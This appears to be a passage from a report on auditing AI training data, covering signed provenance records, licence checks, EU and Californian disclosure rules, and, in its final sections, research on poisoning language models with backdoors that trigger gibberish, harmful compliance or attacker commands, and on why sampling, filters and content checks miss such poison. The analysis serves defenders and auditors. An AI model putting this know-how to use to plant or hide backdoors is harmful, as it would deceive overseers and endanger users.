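A manifest can be false even if it is complete and correctly signed. In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera. Within days the photographer Adam Horshack used the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which merges several shots into one, to get a valid signature on a picture taken with an uncertified camera. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), he did this without breaking the camera's cryptography. By late September he had also got his certified camera to sign an AI-generated picture.

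Nikon suspended the service and then revoked every certificate it had issued, so genuine photographs lost their proof of origin along with the fakes. The fakes could still pass because, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains, the available checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack turned that check on, his pictures failed. The service was still off a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

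An auditor who receives signed training data should therefore find out whether the verification software checks for revocations. That check wouldn't have helped in the first weeks of the Nikon case, because the company hadn't revoked anything yet. C2PA's guidance treats a valid signature traceable to the recording device as assurance against some attacks on a model, but the pug image in the Nikon case also had such a signature.

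### Bills of materials and signed pipeline records

An AI bill of materials lists everything that went into an AI system, including its datasets, code, settings and trained parameters. The idea comes from software security, where a bill of materials lists the packages that a program depends on. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, now have versions for AI.

Signed pipeline records document the steps between those components. In-toto, an open-source framework, has a standard format for attestations, which are signed, machine-checkable claims tied to a particular file, dataset or training run. Each in-toto record contains the hashes of a step's inputs and outputs. If one step's output has the same hash as the next step's input, an auditor knows that nobody changed the data in between. Sigstore, another open-source project, provides tools for signing these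 records.

In August 2026, *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026) introduced Apache Sourcelume, a newer project that deals specifically with training data. It adds signing and a registry to existing standards for describing datasets. According to Nierbeck and Goodyear (2026) in *Tiny model, full provenance*, Sourcelume gives licensing claims a common form and a permanent address so that other people can check them. They stress that it is not a certification authority and doesn't decide whether the claims are true.

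| Project | What it records | What exists | How far its makers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TAIBOM* | Each dataset's hash, source, licence, version and access time, with links to code and trained parameters | A data model and a software toolkit | A comparison of features with other formats, with no measurements |
| *AIBoMGen* | Hashes of the datasets, base model and outputs, plus settings and software environment | A working prototype | Training jobs of 13 to 231 seconds on one computer with a consumer graphics card |
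| *Attesting LLM Pipelines* | Dataset versions, hashes and sampling rules, plus code, settings and random seeds | A design that uses in-toto and Sigstore | A plan for an evaluation |
| Apache Sourcelume | A dataset's origin, custody and licence, and each dataset's share of a model's training tokens | A specification, a registry and tools | Dataset records for one public corpus, the Danish DFM Mímir |

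None of these tests comes close to the example corpus in scale. *AIBoMGen* took about 0.4 seconds to produce each record, however long the training lasted, but its timing test varied only the number of passes over the data, and hashing time depends on the amount of data. Hashing a terabyte would take closer to the 35 minutes estimated above. The prototype also accepts only a few approved kinds of TensorFlow job on tables and images, and its users can't run their own code, so the developer of the 13-billion-parameter model couldn't use it without major changes.

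*Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes a gate that checks each incoming file before anyone can use it. The gate would verify that the signed claims refer to the exact bytes received, then admit, block or quarantine the file and log the reasons. An auditor could use that log to see which files had arrived without good evidence and what the developer did about them.

Sourcelume's trial on the Danish corpus used the tables in the corpus's own published report. It showed that the format can hold the information in such a report, but it didn't test whether the report was right. A newer type of record covers models. For the example model, it would list the web crawl with 255 billion tokens and the archive with 5 billion, and the developer would mark the disclosure as complete, partial or undisclosed. Marking it "undisclosed" is useful because an auditor can plan around an admitted gap, but "complete"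 is still only the developer's claim. An auditor should also check that each dataset record includes a hash or a Merkle root, because only a hash ties the description at a permanent address to particular files.

### Can a hash check detect poisoning?

*TAIBOM* presents poisoning detection as one of its four main uses, and its comparison table lists no rival format as supporting it. However, *TAIBOM* acknowledges in the accompanying text that CycloneDX also supports hash checks, so TAIBOM's advantage is smaller than the table suggests. The advantage comes mainly from its signatures and its links from each dataset version to the models trained on it.

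The hash check catches only changes made after the certifier hashed the data, so it would miss the freelancer's hundred articles. A failed check doesn't prove poisoning either, because correcting a misspelt headline also changes the hash. *AIBoMGen* relies on the same kind of check and acknowledges that poisoned but valid datasets will evade it.

"Tamper detection" would be a more accurate name. TAIBOM itself cautions that "trusted" does not mean secure and that its guarantees assume trustworthy dataset providers. An auditor worried about poisoning can't make that assumption.

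Their suggestion for very large datasets would weaken even the tamper check. Because signing petabytes of data is hard, they propose hashing and signing only a sample of the blocks. Suppose a certifier hashes a random 1% of the blocks, and an attacker then alters one document in each of 100 different blocks. The sample has about a 63% chance of including at least one altered block. That chance falls to 1% if the attacker alters a single document, and to zero if the attacker knows which blocks the certifier chose and avoids them.

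A Merkle tree makes sampling largely unnecessary, since the certifier signs only the 32-byte root, however big the dataset is. Most of the work is reading and hashing the data. One processor core running at 500 megabytes a second would take about 23 days to process a petabyte, but a hundred cores could finish in under six hours.

### Carrying a certificate through legitimate changes

Developers change data for good reasons before they train on it. For a certificate to remain useful, every change needs a signed record with the Merkle root before and after, the exact version of the program that made the change, its settings, and who ran it. The other information needed in the record depends on the kind of change.

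*Removing duplicates and filtering.* Suppose the crawl in the example first collected 340 million pages. The developer removed 60 million duplicates and filtered out 25 million pages of spam, which left 255 million. The remaining pages haven't changed, so their hashes are the same. An auditor with both lists of hashes, about 19 gigabytes in total, can confirm that every page in the new version was also in the old one, which proves the developer added nothing during these steps. The check works only if the filter removes whole pages. If it also deletes phone numbers from the pages it keeps, each edited page has a new hash, and the developer must record which new hash replaced which old one.

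Removing documents can make some findings false but not others. If a certifier has correctly established that no page contains a certain trigger phrase, that remains true of any subset. A finding about proportions may no longer hold. If 2% of the archive is spam and the developer deletes half of the other articles, the share of spam rises to almost 4%. According to C2PA's guidance, an attacker can also poison a model by tampering with how the data is divided or the order in which it is used in training. The record should therefore include the random seed, the number that determines how the software shuffles the documents.

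*Tokenising.* Before training, software converts the text into numbers that represent tokens. This changes every file, so the original hashes no longer match. However, the same tokeniser (the program that does the conversion) with the same settings always converts the same text into the same numbers. An auditor can take a document from the certified text, tokenise it again, and check the result against the root of the tokenised version. If 3,000 randomly chosen documents all match, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the documents are wrong. In the example corpus, almost 260,000 documents could still have been altered, so an auditor worried about poisoning should ask for a complete rerun. Tokenising a terabyte of text takes very little computation compared with training a model on it.

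*Deletion requests.* Suppose a journalist asks the archive to remove three articles. The supplier deletes them, and the certifier rebuilds the tree from the stored hashes in a few minutes and certifies that version 2 is version 1 without those three documents. If the certifier arranges the hashes in numerical order, the supplier can also prove that an article is gone by showing that two hashes are next to each other in the tree and that the deleted article's hash would fall between them. For the example corpus, this proof takes two sets of 28 hashes, or 1,792 bytes. It works only for exact copies, because a version with one comma changed has a different hash and could be anywhere in the tree.

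The old certificate still matters after a deletion. A model trained in March on version 1 learned from all three articles, and a certificate for version 2 describes a version the model was not trained on. An auditor needs the root of the version used in training, so suppliers and developers have good reason to keep every signed root, not just the latest.

A single unrecorded change to the files breaks the chain of custody. If an engineer repairs garbled characters in 40,000 pages and keeps no record, those pages no longer match anything the certifier signed. The repair may be harmless, but the auditor should treat the pages as uncertified until someone traces them back to the originals or examines them again.

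## Testing what suppliers and developers say about origin and licence

An auditor who knows exactly which files a certificate covers must still check whether the statements about them are true. Nearly all of those statements come from the people who made the dataset or trained the model. Researchers who checked dataset licences on a large scale found that most were missing or wrong on the sites where developers look them up. Developers' summaries of their training data are harder to check because outsiders rarely see the data.

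### What a datasheet contains

The best-known form of dataset documentation is the datasheet, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists questions for a dataset's makers to answer about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and how they will distribute and maintain it. Several of the answers would help a safety auditor, including who collected the data (such as employees, contractors or crowdworkers), whether the dataset depends on outside web pages that might change, and whether the makers kept the raw data from before cleaning. If the owner of the newspaper archive answered fully, an auditor would learn that some of the text came from freelancers or from readers' comments.

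Gebru and colleagues worded the datasheet questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They don't want software to fill in the answers, because datasheets are partly meant to make a dataset's creators think. They also write that datasheets are not meant to verify what a dataset contains or to track its provenance. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that the existing questions already cover part of what a security reviewer needs, and proposes some extra ones about security. Extra questions won't help much with poisoning, since a supplier who knew about a planted article would presumably have deleted it.

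Later formats make the same kind of information machine-readable. Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, records a dataset's description, licence, files and structure, so a program can find and load the data without a person reading the documentation. As with the Data & Trust Alliance's fields, the supplier fills in the entries, and software can't check whether they are true.

### Tracing 1,858 datasets back to their makers

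The main evidence on how reliable such entries are comes from Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*. They audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 widely used fine-tuning collections, and followed five steps for each dataset:

1. Gather every licence reported for it on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code (three sites where developers find datasets), in its research paper, and in the collection that includes it.
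2. Look for a licence that the dataset's own makers gave to the data, and ignore any that covers only the accompanying code.
3. Record the type of licence, or "unspecified" if there isn't one.
4. Classify it by whether it allows commercial use, requires credit, and requires adaptations to carry the same terms. If there are several licences, apply the strictest.
5. Record other details that a lawyer might weigh, such as where the text first came from and who made the dataset.

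The researchers then compared their results with what each site showed. The last two rows below come from adding up cells in their published table.

| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence shown | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Same category of use as the researchers found | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| Datasets shown as open to commercial use | 519 | 462 | 351 |
| Of those, datasets whose makers allow only non-commercial or academic use | 58 (11%) | 122 (26%) | 7 (2%) |

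Most of the disagreement comes from missing licences, but the licences that do appear aren't reliable either. Hugging Face showed a licence for 569 of the datasets. The researchers agreed with its category in 260 cases, fewer than half, and disagreed in 134. In the other 175, they couldn't find any licence from the dataset's makers. Some of the disagreements are arguable, because the researchers counted OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence.

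Carelessness seems to have been the usual cause of these licensing errors. People who uploaded datasets often assumed that the licence on a project's code also covered its data. This helps auditors somewhat, because a certifier can catch honest mistakes by checking the original page.

Manual tracing cut the share of datasets with no known licence from about 70% to 31%. The makers of the remaining 570 may have deliberately attached no licence or forgotten to add one, and more searching won't reveal which. Newer datasets were better documented. Of those released in 2023, 12% had no licence, compared with at least half in most years before 2022. But documentation remains weak more generally, judging by the 2026 audit of 29,000 dataset descriptions by Sivizaca Conde and colleagues.

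The tracing also goes back only as far as the dataset's makers. Mahari and colleagues recorded what the makers said about their own data, and note that most makers assume they own it. Much of the text came from Wikipedia, social media and the wider web, and the record of the original sources is often lost when people repackage one dataset inside another. For a safety auditor, losing the source is worse than losing the licence, because the auditor can no longer tell which parts strangers could have written.

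### What checking would cost

Mahari and colleagues don't report what the audit cost, but it clearly took a lot of work. Volunteers read about 500 academic papers to find the original sources of the text, and MIT Sloan's *Bringing transparency to the data used to train artificial intelligence* reports that the project has contributors from 20 countries. At one hour per dataset and the $200 an hour assumed earlier, auditing the 1,858 datasets would cost about $370,000, or only $200 each, and 570 of them would still have no known licence. The researchers published their results, so nobody has to pay for the same work again unless a licence changes.

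The cost of certifying origin therefore depends much more on the number of separate sources than on the number of documents. The newspaper archive is cheap to check. After reading the contracts, a certifier could draw 300 articles at random and ask the newspapers for records of who wrote each. At twenty minutes an article, that would take 100 hours and cost $20,000.

Such a sample is good at catching broad misstatements. If 300,000 of the 5 million items were actually reader comments, the certifier would expect to find about 18 in the sample and would almost certainly find at least one. If all 300 sampled articles were correctly described, the certifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the items were misdescribed, but that could still mean nearly 50,000 items. The sample would probably miss the freelancer's hundred poisoned articles. If it did include one, the article would pass,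 because the newspaper's records would correctly show that a paid contributor wrote it.

The web crawl would be much harder to check. Suppose its 255 million pages came from 5 million websites. Spending one minute on each site would take 83,000 hours, or about forty working years, and cost almost $17 million. A minute is hardly enough to find a site's terms of use, let alone find out who wrote its pages.

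### The European summary

Developers know more than anyone about what went into their models, and two laws now make them publish some of it. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires a public summary of the training content of every general-purpose model on the European market. The form for it is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage of training, and the level of detail depends on the kind of data:

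| Kind of data | What the developer must publish | The example corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets compiled by others | Names of the large ones, and a general description of the rest | None |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images and so on | "Yes, text", for the newspaper archive |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | None |
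| Pages the developer crawled | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, the types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | A long list of domains |
| User data | Whether there is any, and from which services | None |
| AI-generated data | The models that produced it | None |
| Anything else, such as examples written to order | A description in prose | A paragraph about the 50,000 fine-tuning examples |

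Developers report the total amount of text by choosing one of three ranges. The example corpus has 260 billion tokens, which puts it in the middle range, from 1 billion to 10 trillion. A corpus 38 times as large would fall in the same range. Developers also don't have to disclose each source's share, so a reader couldn't tell whether the licensed archive supplied 2% of the corpus or 90%. The advocacy group Open Future had proposed exact sizes and fuller disclosure of licensed data, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for requiring less.

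The domain list is the most useful part for a safety auditor, who could compare it with a list of sites known to have been hijacked. However, it favours big sites, and a lapsed domain with fifty old pages, bought by an attacker, would probably fall outside the top 10%. Smaller companies may list even fewer domains, the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower. The Commission designed the form mainly to help people enforce rights such as copyright and data protection, and it does not cover poisoning or leaked test questions.

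The EU's AI Office, which supervises these rules, can check that a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the requirement with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August. The office has few people for this work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began.

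### How researchers graded the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, collects these summaries and grades each from A+ to F on transparency and usefulness. Its method adapts ideas from quality management in software development. The lab publishes its running results in *GPAI Training Transparency*. As of 2 December 2026, it had found 80 summaries and graded 64. It had also identified 46 models that appeared to need a summary but for which it couldn't find one.

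| Developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | A to A+ | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
| OpenLLM France | A | B+ to A+ | 0 |
| Hugging Face | B+ | B+ | 0 |
| Google | C+ | C | 14 |
| xAI | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | C | D+ | 0 |
| DeepSeek | D+ | D+ | 0 |
| Microsoft | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |

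Small developers of open models did far better than the largest laboratories, so it is hard to argue that companies lack the resources to write a good summary. The small developers also have less to hide, since many advertise their openness. A missing summary doesn't always mean that the developer is secretive, since four of the 46 models belong to IBM, which scored 95 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

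The threat of fines probably led developers to publish more training-data summaries. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summary for the newest models from OpenAI, Google or Mistral. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the researchers who assigned the grades had only five summaries to review, none of them from a leading laboratory. By December 2026 they had 80.

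But the researchers grade what a developer discloses, and can't compare it with the training data. A developer that used user data but ticked "no" for it could still get an A. Maynard makes this point in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, which compares eleven models' summaries. He also found the same top size range ticked for SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

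### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013 covers generative AI systems released since January 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the law's twelve disclosure topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. Requiring sources or owners goes further than the European form, which needs only a "yes" for licensed data. If the developer in the example named the newspaper company, an auditor would know whom to ask about freelancers.

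Developers have not generally answered at that level. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, trace the vagueness to how the law was drafted. After industry groups objected, legislators changed "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary" and allowed general ranges for the number of data points. The law provides no common form and relies for penalties on California's unfair competition law, which lets the state seek up to $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues compared three disclosures and found Anthropic's more detailed than Google's or OpenAI's, though none was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

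xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The March ruling against the company was only a refusal to block the law while the case continues. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* reports that the judge found the company had given no proof of unique datasets, specific sizes or proprietary processes that disclosure would destroy. An appeals court heard arguments on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. The legal research group LawAI expects its decision to shape how courts judge AI transparency requirements in general.

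### How much of a corpus a supplier's certificate can cover

A certificate for a supplier's dataset covers only what the supplier provided. In the example corpus, that is 5 billion of the 260 billion pretraining tokens, or 1.9%. No law requires developers to publish the equivalent figure for real models. The descriptions Open Future quotes for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's models list licensed data alongside public, user-generated and synthetic data, but give no proportions.

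The figure also depends on whether one counts repeated text and on which stage of training one measures. If the developer trained on the newspaper articles four times because it thought them unusually well written, they would make up 20 billion of 275 billion tokens, or 7.3%. In fine-tuning the share is 100%, because the developer bought all 50,000 examples from one firm. It would drop to 25% if the developer added 150,000 conversations with its own users. An auditor should therefore ask for the share at each stage, since an average over the whole corpus would hide the difference.

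Raising the pretraining share substantially would be difficult. The developer would need 51 archives of the same size to match the crawl. It could instead train on the archive alone, but at 20 tokens per parameter, 5 billion tokens is only enough for a model with 250 million parameters, 1/52 of the planned size.

A certifier can still establish something about the rest.

- For crawled pages, the crawler's logs show which address each page came from and when. They don't show who wrote it.
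- For user data, the developer's records link each conversation to an account. Anyone can open an account, including someone who wants to plant text.
- For synthetic data, the developer can show which model produced the text and from what instructions. The text may carry over flaws that the other model picked up from its own training data, and the auditor may know nothing about that data.

A certificate could therefore cover how the developer obtained all the text in the example corpus, but it could cover who wrote the text for at most about 2% of the corpus.

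### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues argue that laws like these rest on three mistakes, which they call gaps.

The *specification gap* is the difference between what lawmakers hope to achieve and what they require. To make this precise, Shen and colleagues distinguish descriptions of a dataset from three kinds of access to it: asking whether a particular document is in the data, seeing part of the data, and seeing all of it. They then match each goal to the least disclosure that would serve it. A writer who wants to know if a model's developer used her novel needs to be able to ask about that novel, but no current law gives her that right. Checking for a particular test question takes the same kind of access. They don't analyse the detection of poisoning, which would probably need more access, because someone searching for an unknown trigger phrase has nothing to look up and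 needs the data itself.

The *enforcement gap* arises when nobody checks the disclosures. Shen and colleagues compare them to nutrition labels in the United States, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. Yet the agency stopped random sampling and won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Training data is harder to check than vitamin content, which anyone can measure by buying the product and sending it to a laboratory. Nobody can reliably work out from a finished model what its developer trained it on.

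Even accurate disclosures may change nothing, a problem called the *impact gap*. Customers may not understand the summaries, and if every good model was trained on much the same web pages, they have no alternative to switch to. Companies may also comply in unhelpful ways. After the United States made sesame labelling compulsory, some manufacturers began adding sesame to their products and declaring it, instead of guarding against cross-contamination. Google's Californian disclosure is a similarly easy way to comply. It covers all the company's generative AI services at once and states that the datasets "may include" copyrighted material, which is bound to be true and so doesn't help anyone make a decision.

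These arguments are strongest against summaries written for the public. Shen and colleagues themselves recommend designing disclosure for intermediaries who have the skill to analyse it, such as safety auditors. An auditor could use a full domain list that would mean nothing to most customers. Only the enforcement gap still applies to auditors, because expertise helps little when the summary is false.

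### Decisions that a list of contents leaves out

Orr objects that even a complete and accurate list of contents would leave out the decisions that shaped the dataset. For example, several laboratories run their own crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these find new pages or prioritise them. Research on other crawlers suggests that such methods favour older, well-linked sites in English. Orr also argues that people write dataset documentation after the fact and make improvised decisions look orderly and inevitable.

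He is concerned with whose interests the data serves, but his objection also matters for safety. If the developer of the example corpus set its crawler to prefer pages that many other sites link to, an attacker could get a planted page collected by buying links to it. If the developer tuned its quality filter to keep pages that resemble exam answers, the filter would tend to keep leaked test questions as well. An auditor could not see either risk in a list of domains, but one who knew about the two decisions would know where to search first.

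An auditor needs to examine the data's contents as well as the decisions behind them, because an engineer might explain every choice frankly without knowing that a poisoned page got through. If time is short, the contents are the better place to start, since a poisoned page is in the data regardless of what anyone intended.

### Trade secrets, lawsuits and a confidential certifier

One of developers' two main reasons for not disclosing more is competition. In the appeal, xAI argues that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. Open Future thinks properly completed European summaries would reveal no real secrets, because the big developers all draw on roughly the same public text. That is plausible for the list of domains, but less convincing for the proportions, the filters and the number of passes over each source, which could differ a great deal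 between companies that crawled the same web. An auditor would need those same details to calculate how much of the training a certificate covers.

The other reason is the risk of being sued. Shen and colleagues point out that a frank disclosure can give copyright owners evidence, so a developer may rationally prefer a small penalty for saying too little. Litigation can also test a developer's account more severely than any regulator has. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a September 2026 hearing at which copyright plaintiffs pointed out that Meta had disclosed only nine magazine issues, from a span of 17 years, as training material. The judge said the idea that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me".

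A certifier bound to secrecy deals well with the first problem. It could inspect the proportions, contracts and crawler settings and publish only its answers to an auditor's questions, such as what share of the training used licensed text, or how many of 2,000 hijacked domains appear in the crawl logs. Rivals would learn very little from answers like "1.9%" and "three". The certifier could also trace a sample of documents to their recorded sources, which people grading public summaries cannot do.

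Secrecy gives less protection against lawsuits. A US court has already allowed copyright owners suing OpenAI to inspect its training data, and a court might order a certifier to hand over its files as well. The developer could try to limit this risk by hiring the certifier to assess only safety, not licences. But the certifier's working papers would still record where the text came from, which a copyright owner would want to know.

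## Looking for poisoned data

Even if a supplier licenses its data properly, describes its origin truthfully and delivers exactly the files that a certifier hashed, some of those files may still be poisoned. Someone has to examine the contents to rule that out. An auditor relying on that examination needs to know how many poisoned documents an attack takes and whether the examiner would have recognised one.

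### How few documents an attack needs

Earlier research on poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. To reach that share of the example corpus, an attacker would have to plant 260,000 documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each one's training data. The documents were designed to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

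The largest of these models have 13 billion parameters and were trained on 260 billion tokens, like the model in the example. Their 250 poisoned documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of their training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest models. In the example corpus, 250 documents would be about one in every million.

On this evidence, the freelancer's hundred articles might be too few to plant a backdoor. That isn't very reassuring, because the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 and could differ for other backdoors. If a developer trains on the archive four times, the repeats may also count toward the threshold.

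Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the attack worked. The models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

Safety training might weaken backdoors planted in pretraining. Souly and colleagues didn't test this with realistic safety training, but in a smaller test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

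### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, directly tested whether a backdoor survives post-training, the stages after pretraining. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text containing some poison, then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command when it encountered the trigger.

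The researchers tried two triggers. One was ordinary text that could turn up on the victim's computer anyway, such as a folder name. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. With poison making up 0.1% of the training tokens, the attack succeeded on these shares of the test prompts:

| Model size | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
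| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. This standard favors the attacker, who would nonetheless have far more than 32 chances against a widely used agent.

Smaller amounts of poison worked much less often. With the rare trigger, the success rate for the 4-billion-parameter model was 0.8% when poison made up 0.01% of the tokens and 1.4% when it made up 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference between them is probably noise. The corpus was the same size in every run, so we can't tell from these results whether the success rate depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus.

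Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard capability tests, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The backdoor also barely showed until fine-tuning had taught the models the format of an agent's conversations, so an auditor who tested only the pretrained model could easily have missed it.

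Attacks grew stronger with model size in that study, but this may not hold for every kind of poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on planted comments that favoured one company over a rival. Fine-tuning on clean data then removed more of the bias from larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. An auditor therefore can't assume that later training always removes poison or that it never does.

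### What a random sample can find

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents in the example corpus, and an auditor draws documents at random. If *k* of the *N* items are poisoned, the probability that a sample of *n* items includes at least one is about 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*. The table uses a sample of 4,000 items, the minimum that China's GB/T 45652-2025 requires people to read, and a reading time of thirty seconds per item.

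| Where the 250 poisoned items are | Items to choose from | Chance that a sample of 4,000 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Time to read that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the pretraining data | 260 million | 0.4% | 3.1 million | 26,000 hours |
| The licensed archive | 5 million | 18% | 60,000 | 500 hours |
| The fine-tuning examples | 50,000 | Over 99.99% | 600 | 5 hours |

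Reading enough of the full corpus would take 26,000 hours, or about thirteen working years, while one person could read enough of the fine-tuning set in a day. Sampling is therefore a sensible way to look for 250 poisoned items in a small purchased dataset, but it is hopeless for a web crawl.

These are the chances that a poisoned item appears in the sample, but a reader still has to recognise it. If readers spot only half of the poisoned items they see, the auditor needs a sample about twice as large, or 6.2 million documents for the full corpus. A larger sample doesn't help if readers can't recognise the poison at all.

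Software can read more, but the rule for passing the dataset matters as much as how much is read. An automated check of 10% of the corpus would include about 25 of the 250 planted documents. Even if the software recognised all 25, the dataset would pass under the Chinese standard's 2% tolerance, because 26 million documents would have been checked. When the check is for poison, one confirmed poisoned document should fail the dataset and start a search for the rest.

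### Scanning everything

The developer could scan all 260 million documents instead. Suppose its software flags every poisoned document and only 0.1% of clean ones. It will flag about 260,000 clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones, so only about one flagged document in a thousand is poisoned. Reading them all would take a person about 2,200 hours and, at the $200 an hour assumed earlier, cost more than $430,000.

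The developer can avoid that cost by deleting everything the software flags, which loses only 0.1% of the corpus. Deletion protects the model if the software catches nearly all of the poison, but it doesn't help an auditor determine whether anyone tried to poison the data. Software that catches 90% of 250 poisoned documents leaves 25, well below the 100 that failed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The same software leaves 250 if the attacker planted 2,500. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch almost everything, and note that some of their own poison reads like ordinary technical writing.

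Developers already filter web pages to remove spam, foreign languages and poor writing. Graf and colleagues tested whether such filters also remove planted text, using a simulation to avoid posting anything on real websites. They replaced comments on crawled pages with planted ones and ran the pages through the filters used for a public training corpus. The filters kept 5.5% of the pages with planted comments and 7.2% of those with natural comments. Because they removed most pages of both kinds, the poisoned share of the remaining pages with comments would have fallen by only about a quarter.

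### How content checks work

Four kinds of check look for poison specifically.

*Word frequencies.* Software counts how often each word appears in the dataset and compares the result with reference text. An odd trigger word would stand out if it appeared in 250 of the 50,000 fine-tuning examples, but probably not if it appeared 250 times among 260 billion pretraining tokens, where many usernames, product codes and misspellings are about as common. The check is also unlikely to detect a trigger that is an ordinary word.

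A model judge is a language model that reads each item and flags it if it looks suspicious. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, a judge could read the whole example corpus for about $26,000, far less than the cost of having people read a useful sample. A judge that reads one item at a time can miss a pattern that appears only across thousands.

*Clustering of embeddings.* An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that similar texts have similar lists. Software looks for a small group of items whose embeddings differ from the rest. This works best when the poisoned items resemble each other and most of the dataset is clean.

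In paraphrasing, another model rewrites every item in different words, so nobody has to find the poison first. Rewriting should destroy trigger phrases and odd patterns of wording, but a good paraphrase keeps the meaning, including any false claims. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned text, the rewriting removed the less natural kinds of poison but kept about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Rewriting also changes every file's hash, so the developer must record it like any other change to certified files.

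These checks are worth running. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tried the first two on a known backdoor dataset with an odd trigger word, and both caught every poisoned example. In another dataset, the answers about food were meant to make a model favour Israel. There, a model judge told what to look for caught every example, while checking word frequencies caught none.

### Poison that looks like ordinary text

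All of these checks assume that poisoned text contains something detectable. This assumption fails for subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection with the trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

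The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. The researchers trained a teacher to write insecure code, which made it behave badly in general, and then had it solve school maths problems. They discarded every solution that had a wrong answer or showed any sign of bad behaviour. A student trained on the rest gave harmful answers to about 8% of neutral questions, including some that recommended murder. Students of well-behaved teachers did so less than 1% of the time. Neither people inspecting the data nor a model judge could reliably find the signal in it.

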